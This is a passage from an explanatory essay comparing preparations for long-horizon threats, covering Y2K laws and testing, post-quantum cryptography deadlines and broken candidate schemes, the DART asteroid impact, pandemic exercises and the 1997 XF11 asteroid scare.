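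The second law, the Y2K Act of July 1999, dealt with lawsuits over the failures themselves. Produce Palace, a Michigan grocer, had filed one of the first after its new cash registers crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. The supplier settled for $250,000. Some estimates that reached Congress put the total legal cost of Y2K as high as $1 trillion.

Under the Y2K Act, a customer had to describe the problem in writing before suing. The supplier then had 30 days to reply and, if it offered a repair, another 60 days to make it. The law limited punitive damages against small businesses, and in most cases a company paid only for its own share of the harm. The Act didn't apply to claims for injury or death, and it covered only failures before 2003.

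Supporters wanted companies to spend their money on programmers instead of lawyers. Opponents, including many trial lawyers and consumer groups, said fear of a lawsuit was one of the best reasons to make repairs. The opponents had a point, but the law passed less than six months before the deadline, when most large companies had already committed to the repairs. A similar law in 1996 could have done more damage. The 1998 law was easier to justify because it encouraged companies to share test results that others could still use.

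### Grading the agencies

Government agencies have no shareholders and can't easily lose their customers, so the House subcommittee that graded their Y2K repairs, led by the California Republican Stephen Horn, relied on embarrassment. Its staff used the agencies' quarterly progress figures to project when each would finish at its current speed. If an agency had 100 systems left and was repairing ten per quarter, it would need two and a half more years. If the deadline was only 18 months away, the agency could expect a bad grade and an awkward hearing.

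The government as a whole got an F for Y2K readiness in June 1998 and a B+ in November 1999. But the agencies supplied the numbers and decided which systems were important enough to count. The official list shrank from more than 8,000 systems in 1997 to just over 6,000 in 1999, partly because agencies retired or merged some of them. Reclassifying an unready system as less important also raised the percentage that were ready. Congress's auditors checked some of the agencies' claims, which made it harder to improve a grade this way.

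### Many deadlines for new encryption

Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption, so governments and companies have had to choose their own dates.

| Set by | Applies to | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | New equipment for national security systems | Must use approved post-quantum methods | January 1, 2027 |
| NSA | Older equipment and custom software in those systems | Update or replace | 2033 |
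| Executive Order 14412 | The most sensitive civilian federal systems | Post-quantum encryption | December 31, 2030 |
| Executive Order 14412 | The same systems | Post-quantum signatures | December 31, 2031 |
| Contractor rule, not yet final | Certain federal contractors | Follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | December 31, 2030 |
| NIST | Systems that follow its standards | Stop using RSA and elliptic curves | Discouraged after 2030, banned after 2035 |
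| Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft | Their own systems | Complete the switch | 2029 |

The NSA published its schedule in 2022, two years before NIST finished the first standards. The rule for new purchases, summarized in Axelspire's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, is one of the cheaper ways to make progress, because buyers would have needed new equipment anyway. Waiting can be expensive, since a router bought this month may stay in use for ten years. The NSA warned on December 2 that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The agency also wants systems whose algorithms are easy to replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). This is sensible, since an AI model just found a new attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacement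 algorithms.

President Trump signed the order for civilian agencies, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), on June 22, 2026. The Federal Register and NIST identify it as Executive Order 14412, but the copy on the White House website carried the number 14409, which some commentators repeat. The order gave each agency 30 days to name an official responsible for the change. It provides no money, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress gives them.

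Two days later, the White House budget office gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan and told them to start by replacing or shutting down systems that can't run the new methods (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Agencies have until 2035 to migrate less sensitive systems.

The contractor rule could affect far more organizations than the order itself. Officials have until about December 19, 2026, to propose it, and must then consider public comments before making it final. Goldberg and Voci argue in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that the rule may be the most important part of the order. Both work for Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites. They expect manufacturers that must add post-quantum cryptography for the government to sell the same products to hospitals and banks. A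 hospital would then get better encryption the next time it bought equipment, even if it had never thought about quantum computers.

That argument is plausible, though Cloudflare also sells products that meet the requirement. Goldberg and Voci mention IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, as an earlier success for federal purchasing power. The example is discouraging, because the White House first set agencies an IPv6 deadline for 2008 and was still setting new ones in 2020. The contractor rule also does little about machines that hospitals already own. For privately owned hospitals and power grids, the order only directs agencies to "assist" with planning and has no equivalent of the SEC's Y2K reports.

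### What a ban from NIST means

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), published in October 2026, is NIST's final plan for retiring quantum-vulnerable cryptography. NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030, meaning that organizations may still use them but accept the risk. It will disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes in 2030, but the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). This change makes sense because a longer key gives little protection against Shor's algorithm.

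The ban binds only federal systems. NIST estimates that the full transition could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from August 2024, when NIST published the first standards, it would end between 2034 and 2044, meeting the 2035 deadline only near the short end of that range. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes NIST as writing that the earlier federal deadlines "leave little margin".

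Agencies had made a poor start before the order. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined whether 24 large agencies had listed their vulnerable systems, estimated the cost of replacement, and tested the new algorithms. No agency had fully done all three, and only one had fully done any of them, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Most agencies' lists left out some of their most sensitive systems. One department said it had more than 4 million devices to track.

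The audit ended in September 2025, so it can't show whether the order has helped. GAO also couldn't embarrass agencies as freely as Horn had, because a list of agencies with weak encryption would be useful to spies and therefore much riskier to publish than a bad Y2K grade. It completed a confidential version first and took a year to prepare the public one, which doesn't name the department with 4 million devices.

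### Why signatures are further behind

Google announced its 2029 target in March 2026, citing better hardware, better error correction and falling estimates of the number of qubits needed. Cloudflare chose the same year in April. Neither company faces a fine for being late, but each controls enough software to make a large difference by itself.

By mid-2026, over two-thirds of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, according to Goldberg and Voci. Across the whole web, at most about four in ten sites support it, according to the digital rights group EFF. The two figures are compatible because Cloudflare turned it on for its customers and a few large sites account for much of the traffic.

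This part of the change is easy because only the browser and the server need to support it. They agree on one secret using an older method and another using a post-quantum one, then combine the two. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to read the traffic. If the server doesn't support the new method, the browser uses the old one, so companies could add it without waiting for everyone else. Combining the methods also immediately protects traffic from anyone who is recording it to decrypt later.

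Signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, had barely begun to change. Companies had less reason to hurry, because attackers can't forge signatures until they have a quantum computer. A website's signature is also useful only if other people's software accepts it, so the organizations that issue certificates, the public logs that record them, the browsers and the servers all have to change.

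The new signatures are much larger too. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main new signature method, has a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. For a common elliptic-curve method, each is 64 bytes. A browser opening a secure site typically receives five signatures and two public keys:

- Elliptic curve: (5 × 64) + (2 × 64) = 448 bytes
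- ML-DSA: (5 × 2,420) + (2 × 1,312) = 14,724 bytes

The extra 14 kilobytes hardly matter for a video, but they can slow down a connection that carries only a few kilobytes. Cloudflare and Google's Chrome team are working on a new kind of certificate that needs less of this extra data.

Google now recommends prioritizing signatures. SecureWorld's *Google Sets 2029 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) reports that Android 17, Google's phone software, will include post-quantum signatures. Machines with certificates built into the hardware will probably be among the last to change. EFF recalls that shop payment terminals were especially late when the industry retired SHA-1, an older security method.

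A computer that has the new methods but still accepts the old ones can be tricked into using the old ones. In 2014 attackers could force browsers and servers back to SSL 3.0, an obsolete protocol that many still supported to work with old machines. Goldberg and Voci complain that the executive order tells agencies to "transition" without saying whether they must turn the old methods off. An agency that left them on could report success in 2030 and still be vulnerable.

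### Pandemic duties without penalties

The International Health Regulations legally required governments to prepare for outbreaks, but for years governments assessed their own preparedness. In 2016, after the West African Ebola epidemic, the WHO and its partners introduced a more independent check, the Joint External Evaluation. A country first scores itself, and then a team of foreign experts visits for about a week, reviews the evidence with local officials, and agrees on scores from 1 to 5 in areas such as laboratories, vaccination and emergency response.

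By the end of 2019, more than 100 countries had gone through an evaluation, which gave health ministers a list of weaknesses to show their finance ministries and foreign donors. But a team could come only if the government invited it, and China, among others, had not. Countries that scored badly faced no penalty, and many had no money to fix the problems the experts found. Banks, by contrast, couldn't refuse their examiners, and a bad rating could lead to a legal order.

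Fines probably wouldn't have solved this. They wouldn't help a poor country build the laboratories it lacks, and punishing a government for a late report might encourage it to hide the outbreak altogether. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member countries adopted in May 2025, relies more on giving both sides something they want.

The most disputed part of the new agreement deals with countries that share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, which companies need to make vaccines and tests. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that most Indonesians couldn't afford. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices.

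The members left the detailed terms to an annex and aimed to finish it by the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026. Developing countries wanted binding contracts with the companies that use the samples. Countries with large drug industries worried that such conditions would slow research. The agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It could take effect without the United States, which has the largest drug industry. The United States had announced its withdrawal from the WHO and took no part in the final negotiations.

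## Testing defenses before the threat arrives

A deadline can make an organization install a defense, but only a test can show whether the defense works. None of the four fields could test against the real threat, so each found a substitute. Cryptographers published their new algorithms and invited everyone to try to break them. NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid that endangered nobody. Y2K teams set computer clocks forward to 2000. Officials talked through the decisions they would make in fictional pandemics and asteroid impacts. Only some of these tests forced someone to act on a bad result.

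### An open invitation to attack

Nobody can prove that a practical public-key system is secure, but for many systems cryptographers can prove that a successful attacker would have to solve a particular mathematical problem. They believe the problem is hard because skilled people have tried and failed to solve it. NIST's competition gave more people a reason to try. Teams had to publish their designs in full, and anyone could post an attack. AI developers now similarly invite outsiders to attack their models' safeguards.

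*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) gives the numbers up to July 2022.

| Date | Stage | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted for the first round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | Chosen for standards | 4, with 4 others kept for more study |
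| August 2024 | Published as standards | 3 |

NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition accepted 69 schemes. Attacks knocked out 25 in the first round and did similar damage to another eight in the second, so nearly half failed on security. These counts come from *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2022), in which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compares the process to a demolition derby. Many of the other schemes that dropped out had merged with a similar design, or were slower or bulkier than a rival.

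No quantum computer is large enough to try attacking these schemes, so the attackers had only ordinary computers, and the competition directly tested only resistance to ordinary attacks. Cryptographers expect the schemes to resist quantum attacks because nobody has found a method like Shor's that solves the underlying problems quickly.

The 2024 standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and two signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices. SLH-DSA is slower and has much larger signatures, but it relies on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. NIST included it mainly in case someone breaks the lattice methods. In March 2025 NIST also chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

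### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, was a signature scheme built on an older one called Oil and Vinegar. The public key in Oil and Vinegar is a list of equations in which the unknowns multiply one another, and a valid signature is a solution to all the equations at once. The signer can find one because the unknowns secretly fall into two groups, "oil" and "vinegar", and no equation multiplies two oil unknowns together. Take v² + 3vo + 2o = 20. If the signer picks v = 2, this becomes 4 + 8o = 20, so o is 2. Once the signer has filled in all the vinegar unknowns, the remaining unknowns no longer multiply one another, so even dozens of equations are easy to solve. The published key scrambles the two groups together, so an outsider can't tell which unknowns to fill in.

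Rainbow's designers stacked two of these layers to make the scheme more efficient. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM in Zurich, found a way to remove one layer, leaving an Oil and Vinegar scheme too small to be secure. Breaking a key at Rainbow's lowest security level took 53 hours on a laptop (Howe, Bindel and Manzano, 2022, *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis*). Plain Oil and Vinegar was unaffected, so the weakness came from the layering that made Rainbow more efficient.

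SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, and its main attraction was its short keys. Two computers start from the same elliptic curve, and each takes a secret random walk through a huge network of related curves. They tell each other where they ended up, and each uses its own secret to continue from the other's endpoint. Both arrive at the same result, which becomes their shared key. To make the second walk possible, each computer must also publish where its first walk carried certain points on the starting curve.

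NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round in early July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it using those published points and a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem let them test a guess about part of the secret walk by combining curves into a more complicated object, which splits apart again only if the guess is right. They could recover the walk a few steps at a time, like opening a combination lock that clicks at every correct digit. Breaking the lowest security level took about an hour on a single processor core, and breaking the highest took less than 21 hours. A later program broke the lowest level in 22 seconds.

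Other attacks in 2022 did less harm. NIST researchers found that SPHINCS+, the scheme that became SLH-DSA, was weaker than intended when it used a particular hash function. Its designers replaced the function and kept the rest of the scheme.

### The AI attack on HAWK

In 2022 NIST also asked for additional signature schemes, mostly because it didn't want to rely so heavily on lattices. It received 50, and by May 14, 2026, it had narrowed them to nine. HAWK was the only lattice scheme left, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026). Its signatures were 555 bytes, less than a quarter the size of the smallest ML-DSA signature, and it ran well on simple devices. But its security depended on two assumptions newer than the ones behind the existing lattice standards, and NIST wanted cryptographers to study those assumptions further.

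On July 28 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that nobody had deployed. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack while working with one researcher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the work took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and the attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. Strength is measured in bits, so a key meant to withstand 2^128 steps would fall after about 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

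### How much survival proves

Schneier saw the 2022 attacks as a sign that the process was working, as did Howe and colleagues. It did work for users, because researchers found the flaws in public before NIST had standardized either Rainbow or SIKE. The companies that had tried SIKE had used it only alongside an older method, so their data remained as safe as before. Without a competition, some companies would probably have chosen schemes on their own, and fewer people would have tried to break those schemes.

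The timing of these breaks is less reassuring. Rainbow dated from 2005 and was one of the seven finalists, and SIKE had come through three rounds. At least two of the 15 third-round candidates were broken only after more than four years of public attack. Kani's theorem had been in print throughout, but nobody had applied it to SIKE. A flaw in one of the winners could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

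The winners weren't a random sample of the 15, and lattice problems had received more attention than the ideas behind Rainbow or SIKE. Still, their survival shows only that nobody has published a successful attack. An intelligence agency that found one would usually keep it secret. Schneier mentions an exception, in which a unit of the Israeli military published a method that weakened three lattice finalists shortly before NIST made its choice. The damage was too small to rule them out, and two of the three are now ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

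The record of post-quantum schemes from 2017 to 2022 is less impressive now that AI models can attack them with little effort, because only a few hundred specialists then understood some of these schemes well enough to attack them. More schemes will probably fail as these attacks continue, but one that survives several years of attacks by both people and AI models will deserve more confidence than any post-quantum scheme does today.

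### Hitting a harmless asteroid

On September 26, 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 meters wide that orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, from roughly a kilometer away. The spacecraft weighed about 580 kilograms and was traveling at 6.1 kilometers per second. It steered itself during the final approach and struck within 25 meters of its target's center.

NASA chose a pair of asteroids because a small push is much easier to measure when one asteroid orbits another. Through most telescopes the two look like a single point of light, which dims slightly whenever one passes into the other's shadow. Astronomers time these dips to measure how long the smaller asteroid, Dimorphos, takes to complete an orbit. A change of a few minutes in a 12-hour orbit adds up with each orbit and soon becomes easy to detect, whereas the effect of the same push on an asteroid orbiting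 the Sun alone could take years to detect.

NASA had defined success for DART as a change of at least 73 seconds in Dimorphos's orbital period. It first announced that the impact had shortened the orbit by 32 minutes, give or take two, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, refined this to 33 minutes, give or take one, and got the same answer from two separate methods.

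If the spacecraft hit, its momentum alone would change the asteroid's orbital period by about seven minutes, nearly six times the 73-second threshold. The threshold therefore mainly tested whether NASA could hit a small asteroid at high speed and measure the effect. The difference between those seven minutes and the actual change of 33 minutes was more informative. It came from rock that the impact threw into space, which pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, like rocket exhaust.

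### Working out the extra push

Engineers express the help from the debris as a momentum enhancement factor, β. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, define it with this equation:

MΔv = mU + m(β − 1)(Ê · U)Ê

M is the asteroid's mass and Δv is the change in its velocity. The spacecraft's mass is m, its velocity relative to the asteroid is U, and Ê is the overall direction of the debris's momentum. The term mU is the push from the spacecraft itself, and the rest is the recoil from the debris. If the debris flies straight back along the spacecraft's path, the equation becomes

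β = MΔv / mU

A β of 1 means that the debris added nothing, and a β of 2 means that it doubled the push.

*High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) gives DART's momentum. Cheng and colleagues calculated from Dimorphos's new orbit that it had slowed by 2.7 millimeters per second. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) gives Dimorphos's mass as about 3 billion kilograms.

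- Spacecraft's momentum: 579 kg × 6,145 m/s = 3.56 million kg·m/s
- Change in the asteroid's momentum: 3 billion kg × 0.0027 m/s = 8.1 million kg·m/s
- β = 8.1 / 3.56 = about 2.3

The debris therefore pushed about 1.3 times as hard as the spacecraft. This calculation treats the impact as exactly head-on, though it was slightly off. The mass is a larger source of error, because it could be half a billion kilograms higher or lower, which alone would put β anywhere from 1.9 to 2.7.

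In 2023 the most quoted value of β was 3.6. Cheng and colleagues had to assume a density for Dimorphos, so they used 2,400 kilograms per cubic meter, the same as for the pair as a whole, and gave a range of 2.2 to 4.9 for other plausible densities. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026) have since estimated its density at only 1,540 kilograms per cubic meter in *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*. A lighter asteroid takes a smaller push to slow by the same amount, so the estimate of β has fallen toward the bottom of the 2023 range, although the measured change in the orbit is the same.

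Makadia and colleagues got their density by measuring how DART had changed the pair's orbit around the Sun. Volunteers around the world timed 22 occasions when Didymos passed in front of a star. The pair's speed had changed by 11.7 micrometers per second, which gave a β of 2.0, give or take 0.3, for the two asteroids together. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, instead reconstructed the debris from spacecraft and telescope images and got a β of 2.1 for Dimorphos. In their representative model, debris leaving at more than a meter per second made up 4 percent of the ejected mass but provided 71 percent of the extra push. A bright plume of slow dust may therefore add very little to the push.

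The factor determines how much warning people need. Suppose an asteroid of Dimorphos's mass were orbiting the Sun alone, and a spacecraft like DART changed its speed by 2.7 millimeters per second along its path. After ten years, the asteroid would be about 2,600 kilometers from where it would otherwise have been, partly because the change in speed alters the length of each orbit. Shifting it by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometers, would take roughly 25 years. Without the extra push from debris, it would take more than 55. With less warning, NASA would need a heavier spacecraft or more than one.

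### What one rubble pile leaves unknown

Dimorphos appears to be a rubble pile, a heap of rocks held together by weak gravity. A solid asteroid might throw off less debris and get a smaller push. Even for rubble piles, a single value of β doesn't determine the asteroid's strength, porosity and friction, since simulations can produce similar values from quite different combinations of them. DART's target was unusually well studied because astronomers had been timing its orbit since 2003, whereas engineers planning a real deflection might have only the asteroid's brightness and a rough guess at its composition.

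The European spacecraft Hera reached the pair in late 2026 and is now examining the damage. Before it arrived, scientists disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, changed the asteroid's overall shape or barely altered it. YubaNet's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reprints a release in which Hera's chief scientist, Patrick Michel, told the European Space Agency that the answer was "all three at once". The crater takes up one whole face, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in 2022.

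Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that Dimorphos now tumbles as it orbits. It used to keep the same face toward Didymos, as the Moon does toward the Earth. Hundreds of boulders surround the pair, and Hera will have to watch for them as it moves closer.

A crater that size suggests that a harder hit might have broken Dimorphos apart. Breaking up an asteroid can help if the pieces scatter widely, but some might still hit the Earth. Hera should make it easier to judge how likely a breakup is. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) says that Hera will release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior. Scientists also expect Hera to measure the asteroid's mass early that year, which will remove the largest uncertainty in β. Hera can't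 show how a solid rock or metal asteroid would respond, because that would take another impact.

### Setting the clocks forward

Y2K teams could simulate the real threat more closely than the other fields could, because a computer behaves much the same whether the year is 2000 or its clock merely says so. A team would copy a system onto a separate machine, set the clock to a few minutes before midnight on December 31, 1999, and let it run. The team then tried other dates that might cause errors, such as February 29, 2000, because some programmers knew that most century years aren't leap years but not that every fourth one is. Testers could also add several years to every date in a set of old records and check that the program still gave the right answers.

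The separate machine was important because a false date on a live system could make software licenses expire or cause a cleanup program to delete files that suddenly looked old. Many organizations couldn't afford a full copy of their systems, so they tested one piece at a time and relied on suppliers' assurances for the rest.

Those assurances had large gaps. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of how the US Air Force handled Y2K, quotes one supplier as saying that its products would not be compliant if any other part of the customer's computer system wasn't. Suppliers also had a financial interest in declaring old products faulty, since that could help them sell new ones. In a two-day trial at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi in May 1999, systems already certified as compliant showed date errors when they ran together.

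Independent verification was meant to catch what the repair team had missed. A contractor or a separate group inside the organization reviewed the repaired code and repeated some of the tests. A programmer who didn't know that a date was hidden inside an account number wouldn't think to test it, but an independent reviewer might. GAO urged federal agencies to have outsiders check their most important systems, partly because program managers had reported work as finished when it wasn't.

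Neither method could show whether thousands of companies' repaired computers would still work together, so Wall Street tested them together. Fewer than 30 firms held a trial run in July 1998, and about 400 joined the stock exchanges and clearing houses for a full test over several weekends in March and April 1999. They set their computers to December 29, 1999, and sent through practice trades. Trades then took three business days to settle, so these would settle on Monday, January 3, 2000. The firms worked through the simulated days that followed and checked that money and shares ended up in the right accounts. Date errors affected about 0.02 percent of transactions.

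That was strong evidence for the trades the firms had practiced, but nobody can test every combination of date, program and input. Some Air Force commanders wanted a guarantee anyway. The National Academies' study describes staff spending days on reports about systems so unimportant that their users would happily have switched to pencil and paper. One group of military auditors took the position, "If it's got power, check it," and staff checked refrigerators, sprinklers and a Toyota Land Cruiser. One man said he had wasted ten months of his life. Ranking systems by importance would have avoided much of this work, but commanders feared having to explain any failure, however small.

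The Air Force also needed plans for operating if computers failed despite the tests. It already had such plans, but some bases couldn't find theirs, and many covered a single unit without considering the other units it depended on.

### Rehearsing a pandemic

Pandemic planners rehearsed decisions because they couldn't release a dangerous virus to test their defenses. In a tabletop exercise, the organizers reveal an invented outbreak in stages, and the players decide how to respond based on the information they have. The final death toll proves very little, since the organizers choose the virus, but the exercise can expose real confusion among the players. If experienced officials can't agree on who may close an airport, the law or the plan is probably unclear.

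The Dark Winter exercise of June 2001 simulated a terrorist release of smallpox in three American states. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself, and former officials filled most of the other posts. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. After two simulated weeks, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states, and the vaccine was almost gone. The players argued over whether Washington or the governors should control travel and the National Guard, and they never had a clear picture of where the virus was. Critics later objected that the organizers had assumed each patient would infect ten others, well above most estimates for smallpox. A slower outbreak would have killed fewer people, but the players would still have needed to settle who was in charge.

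The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X, a pandemic exercise, in Washington in May 2018, the same month that the White House gave up its separate directorate for epidemics. In the scenario, a group that wanted to reduce the world's population had engineered a new virus, which first appeared in Germany and Venezuela. Former Senate leader Tom Daschle played one of the president's advisers, alongside a serving member of Congress and several former heads of health agencies. There was no vaccine, and after 20 simulated months about 150 million people had died worldwide. The organizers recommended developing the ability to make vaccines against an unfamiliar virus within months, strengthening public health departments and creating a national plan for using all the country's hospitals.

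Crimson Contagion was much larger, and most of its players were people who would have to respond to a real pandemic. The US health department ran it from January to August 2019 with 12 states, more than a dozen other federal agencies, and many local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. Planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

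According to the health department's draft report from October 2019, the department was supposed to lead the response but lacked both the money for it and clear authority over other agencies. State officials didn't know where to send requests for equipment, and American factories couldn't make enough masks and other supplies. Think Global Health pointed out that specialists had been warning of such problems for two decades.

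### Rehearsing an asteroid impact

NASA and the US disaster agency FEMA have held similar exercises for asteroids since 2013, and specialists run others at their conferences. In a 2019 exercise, the players deflected the main body of an imaginary asteroid, but a fragment destroyed much of New York. In a 2021 exercise, they had only six months' warning of an impact in central Europe and concluded that no spacecraft could be ready in time, so they could only evacuate.

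In the April 2024 exercise, participants had 14 years to prepare for a hypothetical asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2038. It could be from 60 to 800 meters wide, and the Sun would hide it from telescopes for the next seven months. The participants could wait, send a spacecraft to look at the asteroid, or start building one that could deflect it. Many wanted better information quickly but doubted that anyone would pay for a mission while the asteroid might still miss, and one expected Congress to tell them to wait.

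Researchers also use invented asteroids for technical work. *Momentum transfer coefficient constraints for the 2024 PDC25 Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario* (2025) deals with the enhancement factor for one of them. In a real emergency, planners would also have to estimate that factor, using DART's results from a single asteroid.

### Flaws that nobody has to fix

NIST could drop a broken algorithm because it decided which ones became standards, and a bank whose computers failed a Y2K test had to repair them before an examiner came back. An exercise, by contrast, usually ends with recommendations to people who didn't attend. After Crimson Contagion, the health department could report that it lacked authority and money, but only the White House and Congress could provide them, and neither had to respond. The department also didn't publish the draft report, so few voters could have asked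 about it before *The New York Times* obtained a copy in March 2020.

The result of a tabletop exercise is also easier to dispute than a cryptographic attack. When Beullens broke Rainbow, other cryptographers could check the result by running the program. An official who dislikes the outcome of an exercise can say that the virus was unrealistic or that the real staff would have done better, and nobody can prove otherwise until there is an outbreak. Dark Winter and Clade X were especially open to the second objection, because most of their players no longer held office.

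Within a few months of Dark Winter, the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. But the anthrax letters had arrived in between, and it is hard to believe that Congress would have paid for so much vaccine without them. The exercise probably helped officials decide what to buy once they had the money.

Exercises seem to work best for flaws that the participants can fix themselves. Astronomers had practiced warning governments about imaginary asteroids for years before they sent the first real notice, for 2024 YR4, in January 2025. Sending it required an agreed procedure and a list of contacts. But keeping a spacecraft ready for an asteroid that arrives with six months' warning would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no government has built one.

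## False alarms, vested interests and public trust

Most years pass without an asteroid impact or a pandemic, so people who warn about them usually look wrong. The public has more reason to stop listening to experts who have raised a false alarm before or who make money from the danger they describe.

### An impact date in 2028

On March 11, 1998, Brian Marsden announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid more than a kilometer wide, would probably pass about 46,000 kilometers from Earth on October 26, 2028. He added in a note to reporters that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the world's clearinghouse for asteroid observations. Other astronomers calculated from his figures that the chance of a collision was at least one in a thousand, and the story led the news around the world.

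According to Chapman's *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999), Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) asked Marsden for the latest observations and waited about two hours for them. They then needed 15 minutes to confirm that the asteroid could not hit in 2028. Its possible positions formed a strip more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide, so nobody knew how far away the asteroid would be, but the whole strip missed the Earth. The one-in-a-thousand figure had wrongly assumed that the asteroid was equally likely to be off course in any direction.

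That evening two colleagues asked Marsden to publish the JPL result. He refused, and reporters who called the next day heard that an impact was still possible. That afternoon JPL astronomers reported finding the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which showed it would miss by almost a million kilometers. The *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

Many reporters credited the old photographs with ruling out a collision in 2028. Chapman calls this a myth, because the observations available in December 1997 were already enough to do so. Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, replied that everyone had been ignoring the asteroid, and that the announcement got astronomers to look for the photographs. He also calculated that without them an impact in 2037 or 2040 would have remained possible, with a chance of up to about 1 in 100,000. Chapman accepted the figure but pointed out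 that undiscovered asteroids were a bigger risk over the same period, so there had been time to check with colleagues.

Chapman is right about the announcement, but Marsden had a point about the neglect. JPL could have ruled out an impact weeks earlier but didn't, because NASA wasn't paying anyone there to make such calculations.

Richard Binzel, who devised the Torino scale, thought astronomers had lost too much credibility in the scare. The scare doesn't seem to have hurt their funding. Asteroids became the second most common subject of messages to NASA's administrator, and ten weeks after the scare, a NASA official committed the agency to the asteroid search that Congress had wanted for years. Hollywood also released two films about impacts in 1998, so the false alarm was at most part of the reason for this attention.

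### Checking without seeming to hide

Astronomers and NASA quickly proposed interim rules. Whoever found a threatening object would at first tell only colleagues, who would try to confirm its orbit within 48 hours. NASA wanted another 24 hours' notice before any public announcement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who Plays Paul Revere When a Comet Is Coming?* reported that astronomers abroad were "aghast" that an American agency wanted to hear first, and that some feared the delay would look like a cover-up.

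They were right to worry. In early 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about one chance in a billion of hitting the Earth several decades later. He gave colleagues two weeks to check the work, then put the paper on a website without publicity. The moderator of an internet newsletter found it and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world picked up the story.

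By December 2001 the International Astronomical Union had settled on a voluntary review procedure, described in its *Position Statement* (2001). Astronomers could submit a predicted impact for confidential review if it scored zero or higher on the Palermo scale, meaning it was at least as threatening as the background risk. The reviewers, who included Milani, Yeomans and Chodas, would normally answer within 72 hours. The astronomers could still publish whenever they wanted.

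Three days is too long if the object might arrive sooner. In January 2004, four images from a telescope in New Mexico led to a prediction of an imminent impact, shortly before President Bush was due to give a speech on space policy. Astronomers disproved the prediction in less than half a day, but an account on SpaceRef credits this largely to unofficial and often unfunded work.

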